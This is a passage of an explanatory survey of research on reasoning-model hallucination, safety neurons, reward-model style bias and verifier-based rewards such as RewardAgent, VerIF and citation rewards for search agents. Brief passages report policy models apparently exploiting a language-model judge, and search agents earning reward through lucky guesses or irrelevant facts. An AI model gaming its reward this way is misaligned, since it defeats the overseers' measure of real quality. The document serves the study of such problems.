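Later work partly disagrees. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models with questions about things that don't exist, reports that reasoning models hallucinate more than others. The reasoning models were better at questions about whether a thing exists but much worse when a question assumed that it did, for example by asking for a date. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models can hallucinate more on simple factual tasks. However, it cites the study by Yao and colleagues as consistently supporting this conclusion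 and leaves out the four models that improved. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the question as open for models with full training.

Reasoning length doesn't seem to be the main cause. *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks answers against a simulated world, gives GPT-5.5 a hallucination rate of 4.8% to 5.0% at every setting, including no reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to about 8% with it, mostly because the model made more mistakes about causes.

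### Neurons for skills and for safety

A neuron in a language model is a unit that outputs one number, its activation. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022), Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for neurons tied to particular tasks in RoBERTa, a 2019 model. They first used prompt tuning, which adds a few trainable inputs before each text without changing the model. They then measured each neuron's average activation at those inputs. If a neuron's activation is usually above this average for positive film reviews and below it for negative ones, that activation alone can classify a review.

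The best single neuron classified 91.6% of film reviews correctly, compared with 91.8% for the whole tuned model. The best neuron in an untrained network reached only 52.8%, so the result wasn't just luck from searching thousands of neurons. Single neurons did less well on some tasks. On three-class tweet sentiment, a classifier using the top neurons scored 56.0%, compared with 70.0% for the model.

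To test whether the model uses these neurons, the team added random noise to them. Accuracy fell much further than when they added noise to randomly chosen neurons. In another experiment, the team left only the top 2% of neurons active in nine of the model's twelve layers and fixed the rest at their averages. Accuracy fell only to 89.3% on film reviews, but from 76.8% to 70.0% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. All seven tasks involved classifying English text, so the study doesn't show that writing or open conversation works the same way.

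In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024), Chen, Wang and colleagues extended the search to safety training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful replies. They compared each neuron's activation on the same text before and after the training, and ranked the neurons by how much their activation had changed. They then ran the two versions side by side and, at each word, copied the activations of the top 20,000 or so neurons from the safety-trained model into the earlier one. A separate model scored the replies, giving safer ones lower scores.

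| Model | Share of neurons copied | Before | With copied activations | After full safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.7% | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.4% | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 2.9% | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 |

Copying the same number of random neurons had no effect. Chen and colleagues put the recovery at over 90% of the trained model's safety performance, which is consistent with the ratio of the final scores. As a share of the improvement from training, the recovery was 100% for Llama 2, 97% for Mistral and 81% for Gemma. On three other sets of harmful requests, that share ranged from 67% to slightly over 100%.

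Many of the same neurons also changed when the team trained the models to be more helpful, but safety and helpfulness training needed different activations. This may be why making a model safer can make it less helpful. The team used the neurons to predict harmful replies before the model wrote them, and these predictions were right 79.4% of the time on average on requests from other test sets.

The copying experiment shows that a small share of neurons is enough to produce most of the effect of this safety training, but not how they do it. The words most closely linked to the top neurons had nothing to do with safety, and included food terms and closing brackets. The training method could only turn neurons' activations up or down, which made neurons a likely place to find the effect. Companies often adjust all of a model's parameters, which might give different results.

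*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) makes a stronger objection to treating neurons as the source of safe behaviour. A neuron of this type processes one position in the text at a time and can't compare words, so it can't identify the harmful word in a request by itself. According to this argument, other parts of the network, called attention heads, must supply the signal, which the neurons strengthen and stabilise. The copying results are compatible with this, since the activations came from a model that had already processed the whole request.

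Researchers have since used the idea to strengthen models that handle images and several languages. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) selects neurons that matter for harmful requests in ten languages, then drops any that matter just as much for harmless ones. Chen and colleagues did not filter their neurons this way, so some of the 20,000 may have general functions that safety training happened to change.

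## Reward models: measuring their errors and adding checks

A reward model scores answers written by a language model, which researchers call the policy model. Developers use the scores to train the policy model towards higher-scoring answers, or to pick the best of several answers. If the scores are wrong, they train the policy model to write worse answers. Hou and Li are the last two authors on four papers about this problem. One measures reward models' errors, and three add checks to catch them.

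### How a reward model learns

A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has chosen the better one. The loss for one pair is:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), with σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the reward model's score. The sigmoid function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability that the chosen answer is better. A gap of 0 gives 0.5 and a gap of 2.2 gives 0.9. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap in favour of the chosen answers.

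No term in the formula represents whether an answer is true. If the chosen answers tend to be longer, the model can lower its loss by rewarding length. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier research in which the longer answer was chosen in 56–63% of pairs in public datasets. Reward models turned this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score. Style bias is the tendency to reward length or formatting instead of correctness.

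*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes an example with three answers about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. The thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, but the wrong answers refer to quantum entanglement instead.

| Answer | Score | Probability that the correct answer is better |
|---|---|---|
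| Correct, 24 words | 4.48 | – |
| Same answer with one wrong word | 4.47 | 0.50 |
| Wrong answer with seven more words | 4.66 | 0.46 |

The error lowered the score by 0.01 points, and adding seven words of padding raised it by more than that. The probabilities come from applying the sigmoid to the score gaps, so they are valid only if the scores are on the scale this loss sets.

### How RM-Bench separates style from substance

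Earlier benchmarks often paired a strong model's answer with a weak model's, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. RM-Bench, published at ICLR in 2025, mostly takes both answers from GPT-4o. For chat, the team used prompting to insert factual errors, and people checked the results. For maths and code, the team sampled several answers and used answer keys or unit tests to find a right one and a wrong one.

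The safety questions test for two opposite mistakes. In 157 cases, the prompt only sounds dangerous, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, and the wrong answer is a refusal. In another 284, the prompt is harmful and the right answer is a refusal. An uncensored version of Llama wrote the wrong answers to these harmful prompts, and a different model wrote the right ones, so a reward model may be able to use style to tell them apart.

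The data table in the October 2024 preprint lists 1,327 items, including 129 for chat. The text gives 183 for chat, which would make the total 1,381.

GPT-4o then rewrote each answer, giving three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Each right version meets each wrong version, which makes nine comparisons:

| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: Markdown |
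|---|---|---|---|
| **Right: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right: Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The right answer has the richer style in the easy comparisons, while the wrong answer has it in the hard ones. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three difficulty levels. Random guessing would score 50%.

The normal pairs are not perfectly matched in length. In chat, the wrong detailed answers average 406 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the right ones 351, so a model that rewards length would lose some points even on these pairs.

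| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

Skywork had the best average of the nearly 40 models, but did worse than guessing on the hard pairs. It scored 28.4% on hard maths and 30.7% on hard code. SOLAR did better on hard pairs than on easy ones, so it seems biased towards plainer answers. A high score on hard pairs is therefore not enough to show that a model ignores style.

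The abstract says that state-of-the-art models average only 46.6% under style interference, but that figure is Skywork's score on the hard pairs. Seven of the top 20 models scored above 50% on those pairs.

Some reward models give separate scores for correctness and length, which should in principle remove the problem. Liu and colleagues tested this on Nemotron. Its correctness scores separated right answers from wrong ones only in safety, where a refusal looks very different from a harmful reply. In maths and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

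The team also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained model can act as a reward model when the probability it gives an answer is compared with the probability the model gave before training. On four datasets, DPO models scored 2.0 to 5.3 points higher than ordinary reward models trained on the same data. Without the comparison to the earlier model, they scored lower than the ordinary reward models on all four.

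### Whether the benchmark predicts training results

A benchmark for reward models is most useful if the reward models that score high on it also train good policy models. The RM-Bench abstract says that the benchmark "strongly correlates" with policy model performance, but the correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), which the main text calls "moderate". RewardBench, an older benchmark, had a correlation of 0.21 (p = 0.51).

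These figures come from only four reward models and the policy models trained with them. The p-values are consistent with 12 data points, presumably the four models in three areas (maths, code and safety). The points are not independent, because each model supplies three of them, but even if they were, a 95% confidence interval for the 0.55 correlation would run from about −0.04 to 0.85. The difference between 0.55 and 0.21 could also be due to chance.

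Two choices may have helped the result. The team used hard accuracy for maths and safety but normal accuracy for code, reasoning that answers about code usually share one style. That is reasonable, but choosing a measure for each domain gives the researchers more room to find a match. Some prompts also share a source with the tests used on the policy models. RM-Bench takes safety prompts from XSTest, which is one of those tests, and code prompts from an extension of HumanEval, and another of the tests also comes from an extension of HumanEval. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) warn about this kind of overlap and list RM-Bench among the benchmarks that reuse existing prompts.

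In a separate test of style alone, scores dropped less after correcting for style for policy models whose reward models had higher hard accuracy in chat. This test is closer to what RM-Bench measures, but it too used only four models.

A later paper, *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), gives more reason for caution. It compared two reward models that write out their reasons, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three other benchmarks. Yet a policy model improved when trained with Qwen3-14B and collapsed when trained with RRM-32B, even though its reward kept rising. The reward models' reasons may explain the difference. On one benchmark, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices had an unsound justification, such as praising an answer's bullet points instead of its empathy, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's.

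Malik and colleagues found that which reward model works best also depends on the policy model. Training can go much worse if the two don't descend from the same base model, regardless of the reward model's benchmark score. *UXBench Pro* (2026) also cites a study of the benchmark RMB in which accuracy on pairs correlated only weakly with results after training. None of this research repeated RM-Bench's own test. RM-Bench is still a good way to detect style bias, but its scores are weak evidence for choosing one reward model over another.

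### Scores since 2024

Scores have risen a great deal. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 97.6% on easy pairs, 96.9% on normal ones and 93.5% on hard ones, an average of 96.0%. In the paper's comparison, an earlier Skywork model of the same size scored 49.3% on hard pairs. The new model was trained on 26 million preference pairs that people and language models had selected from a pool of 40 million, plus some discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

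The base model also affected the scores. With the 26 million pairs alone, a model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 86.5% on hard pairs, while one built on Qwen3 8B scored 70.1%.

This still seems to be the record. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues described the Skywork models as the state of the art in resisting style bias on RM-Bench. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer kind of judge that chooses among scoring guides, reference answers and code checks for each question, and reports that it consistently beats traditional judge models on reward benchmarks. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) uses RM-Bench partly because RewardBench is close to saturation, but a score of 96.0% leaves little room for improvement on RM-Bench too.

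Reward models trained on ordinary data still show style bias. Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on an older Skywork dataset, and it scored 87.6% on easy pairs and 42.4% on hard ones. They estimated how each training pair affected the model's errors at each level of RM-Bench, reweighted the pairs and retrained the model. Hard accuracy rose to 56.6%, but easy accuracy fell to 73.6%, and the average barely changed. The method made the model less biased but no better at finding errors. Because the method used RM-Bench to set the weights, RewardBench 2 is the fairer test, and the model's score on it fell by 1.4 points.

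### RewardAgent: adding checks to the score

A different approach is to leave the reward model alone and check its verdict. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, which appeared at the ACL conference, describe a system called RewardAgent with four parts:

1. A router, itself a language model, reads the instruction and decides which checks it needs.
2. A factuality checker finds the claims on which two answers differ, gathers evidence about them from a search engine or a language model's memory, and scores each answer from 0 to 1. It skips claims that both answers share, which saves searches.
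3. An instruction checker picks out requirements that a program can test, such as a word limit. It writes a short Python program for each one and runs it. Its score is the share of requirements the answer meets.
4. A "judger" adds everything up.

The final reward is:

r = λ·r_RM + Σ w_i·a_i

Here r_RM is the ordinary reward model's score, a_i is the score from checker i, and λ and w_i are weights. The team set every weight to 1.0.

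Suppose the prompt about Schrödinger's cat had also asked for at most 25 words. With the scores from the earlier example, the totals would be:

- Correct answer, 24 words: 4.48 + 1 + 1 = 6.48
- Longer wrong answer, 31 words: 4.66 + 0 + 0 = 4.66

The checks reverse the order. But two checkers can add at most 2 points, so they could not correct a reward model that scored the wrong answer 3 points higher. The right weights therefore depend on the scale of the reward model's scores.

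The team tested RewardAgent on chat questions from RM-Bench, knowledge questions from JudgeBench, and its own benchmark, IFBench. IFBench has 444 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer meets every requirement in the instruction and the other breaks at least one. RewardBench 2 uses a different benchmark also called IFBench.

| System | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard | JudgeBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
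| ArmoRM, the base reward model | 76.7 | 34.6 | 51.9 | 56.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | 83.7 | 50.1 | 74.4 | 69.1 |
| RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini | 86.0 | 60.2 | 68.2 | 72.5 |
| The same with web search | 84.2 | 59.7 | 60.7 | 70.3 |

The overall score includes IFBench. GPT-4o mini alone reached 45.9%, so the gain comes from how the system uses the model. Web search made the results worse, mostly on JudgeBench. Peng and colleagues suggest that this happened because the search results contained irrelevant text, which is also a problem when models use retrieval to answer questions.

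To measure each checker's contribution, the team replaced it with a single request for a score from the same language model. Each checker mainly helped with its own kind of error. Without the factuality checker, the RM-Bench score fell from 73.1% to 54.0%, and without the instruction checker, the IFBench score fell from 75.5% to 60.4%.

The router is a weak point, especially with a small model. When the team chose the right checker by hand, the GPT-4o mini version gained only two to four points on each benchmark, but the Llama 3 8B version rose from 52.9% to 73.1% on JudgeBench. This suggests that most of the Llama version's difficulty there came from choosing the wrong checker.

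The team also used RewardAgent in training, to choose good and bad examples from a 7-billion-parameter model's own answers. Training on these examples raised the model's score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 54.8% to 55.3%. With examples chosen by ArmoRM, the score fell to 51.6%. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the model scored 58.2% with RewardAgent's examples and 52.7% with ArmoRM's. The gain in knowledge is small, but the comparison suggests that training on an ordinary reward model's choices can make a model less accurate.

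Peng and colleagues name two limits. The checkers are far from perfect, as the 72.5% shows, and there are only two of them. An essay can be accurate and the right length but poorly argued, and the system relies on the ordinary reward model to judge the argument.

### VerIF: rewards for following instructions

In *VERIF*, an EMNLP paper, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) replaced the ordinary reward model in reinforcement learning with checks alone. Code checks length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, checks everything else, such as whether the style is friendly. Each scores 1 if the answer meets all the requirements it covers and 0 otherwise. The reward is the average of the two scores, so an answer with the right length and keywords but the wrong tone gets 0.5.

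The team first tested dividing the checks between code and QwQ on IFBench. When the bad answer in a pair broke only a countable requirement, code chose correctly 60.6% of the time and QwQ 31.5%. When it broke only a style or content requirement, code was correct 13.2% of the time and QwQ 48.1%. The last two scores are below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because ties count as errors, but the results still support using code to check countable requirements.

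For training, the team built 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 requirements each. The policy model writes 16 answers to each instruction, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. The table shows strict accuracy on IFEval, where an answer counts as correct only if it meets every requirement.

| Model | Before (%) | After VerIF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TULU 3 SFT | 68.4 | 84.5 |
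| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 59.9 | 75.6 |

TULU 3 SFT is an early stage of TULU 3, an open model. Its developers produced the finished TULU 3 by training this early stage further on about 271,000 preference pairs and some code-checked rewards. The finished model scored 79.7% on IFEval, below the VerIF version, but led by 70.3% to 68.6% on FollowBench, which covers a wider range of requirements. VerIF's clearest advantage is thus on requirements that code can check. General skills changed little. After VerIF training, TULU 3 SFT's score rose from 78.8% to 83.4% on school maths problems and fell from 36.4% to 36.0% on a broad knowledge test.

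Comparing several variants shows where the gain comes from. IFEval accuracy was 81.7% with QwQ checking everything and 74.7% with code checks alone, which ignore about 78% of the requirements in the training data. Replacing QwQ with Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model without long reasoning, gave 76.9%. Peng and colleagues say that removing any part makes the results worse, but on CFBench a version that ignored the countable requirements scored 73%, one point above the full system.

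Checking with QwQ required eight high-end GPUs and took about 180 seconds per batch, roughly 80% of the time for each training step. The team therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter checker on 130,000 of QwQ's judgements. The checker runs on one GPU, and the policy model trained with it reached 80.0% on IFEval.

The authors also warn that a language model used as a judge may be biased or open to manipulation. Rewards rose faster in training when a language model did all the checking, perhaps because the policy model had found answers that the judge wrongly scored highly. The training data is also only in English.

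### Rewarding search agents for their evidence

A search agent is a language model that searches the web over many steps before it answers. Developers often reward it only for a correct final answer, so it can earn the reward with a lucky guess or by checking only part of the question. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) add a reward for proving the steps.

Take the invented question "Which river flows through the city where the discoverer of radium was born?" A language model splits it into three statements with blanks: a person discovered radium, that person was born in a city, and a river flows through that city. A second model then checks the agent's final response in three steps:

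1. The response must name the person, city or river in each statement.
2. The web pages it cites must support the completed statement.
3. A chain of supported statements must link each one to the final answer. This stops the agent from collecting credit for true but irrelevant facts.

An agent that names Marie Curie, Warsaw and the Vistula, with good citations, proves all three statements. One that only cites a page about the Vistula in Warsaw proves one. The full reward is:

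R = (1 − α)·R_o + α·R_o·R_r

R_o is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. R_r is the share of statements proved, divided by the best share among the eight attempts at that question. A wrong answer receives a total reward of 0, however good its citations. With α = 0.3, the thorough agent receives 1.0 and the hasty one receives 0.7 + 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.8.

The table shows accuracy for a 30-billion-parameter agent on four tests of difficult web searches.

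| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Answer-only reward | With citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 20.5 | 18.9 | 24.8 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.7 | 26.1 | 33.3 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 54.3 | 52.0 | 57.7 |
| GAIA | 50.8 | 51.1 | 56.3 |

In these tests, the agent could use up to 128,000 tokens of text, twice the training limit. The citation reward's average lead over the answer-only reward was 6.0 points at this higher limit and 2.6 points at the training limit. The answer-only agent had learned to make fewer searches, which worked for short tasks but left it with little use for the extra tokens. The agent trained with the citation reward searched more as training went on.

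On a set of BrowseComp questions that every version had solved, it still proved only 5.2 out of 10.1 statements on average, compared with 4.0 for the answer-only agent.

A smaller, 4-billion-parameter agent scored 17.5% on BrowseComp with the full method. Without the chain requirement, it scored 15.1% because it learned to collect unrelated facts. When the reward gave credit for citations in wrong answers, the agent scored 13.3%, below the 14.1% it scored before reinforcement learning.

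The reward also depends on the model that does the checking. Zhang and colleagues compared its decisions with human ones and found that it judged 97.7% of names and 95.1% of statements correctly, but the sample covered only ten of the agent's attempts.

The method needs questions that split neatly into statements, which many real requests don't. The team used artificial questions made from knowledge graphs. The training carried over to writing research reports, where the larger agent scored 41.99 out of 100, compared with 39.30 for the answer-only version. Another language model graded those reports, so the result could reflect that model's bias.
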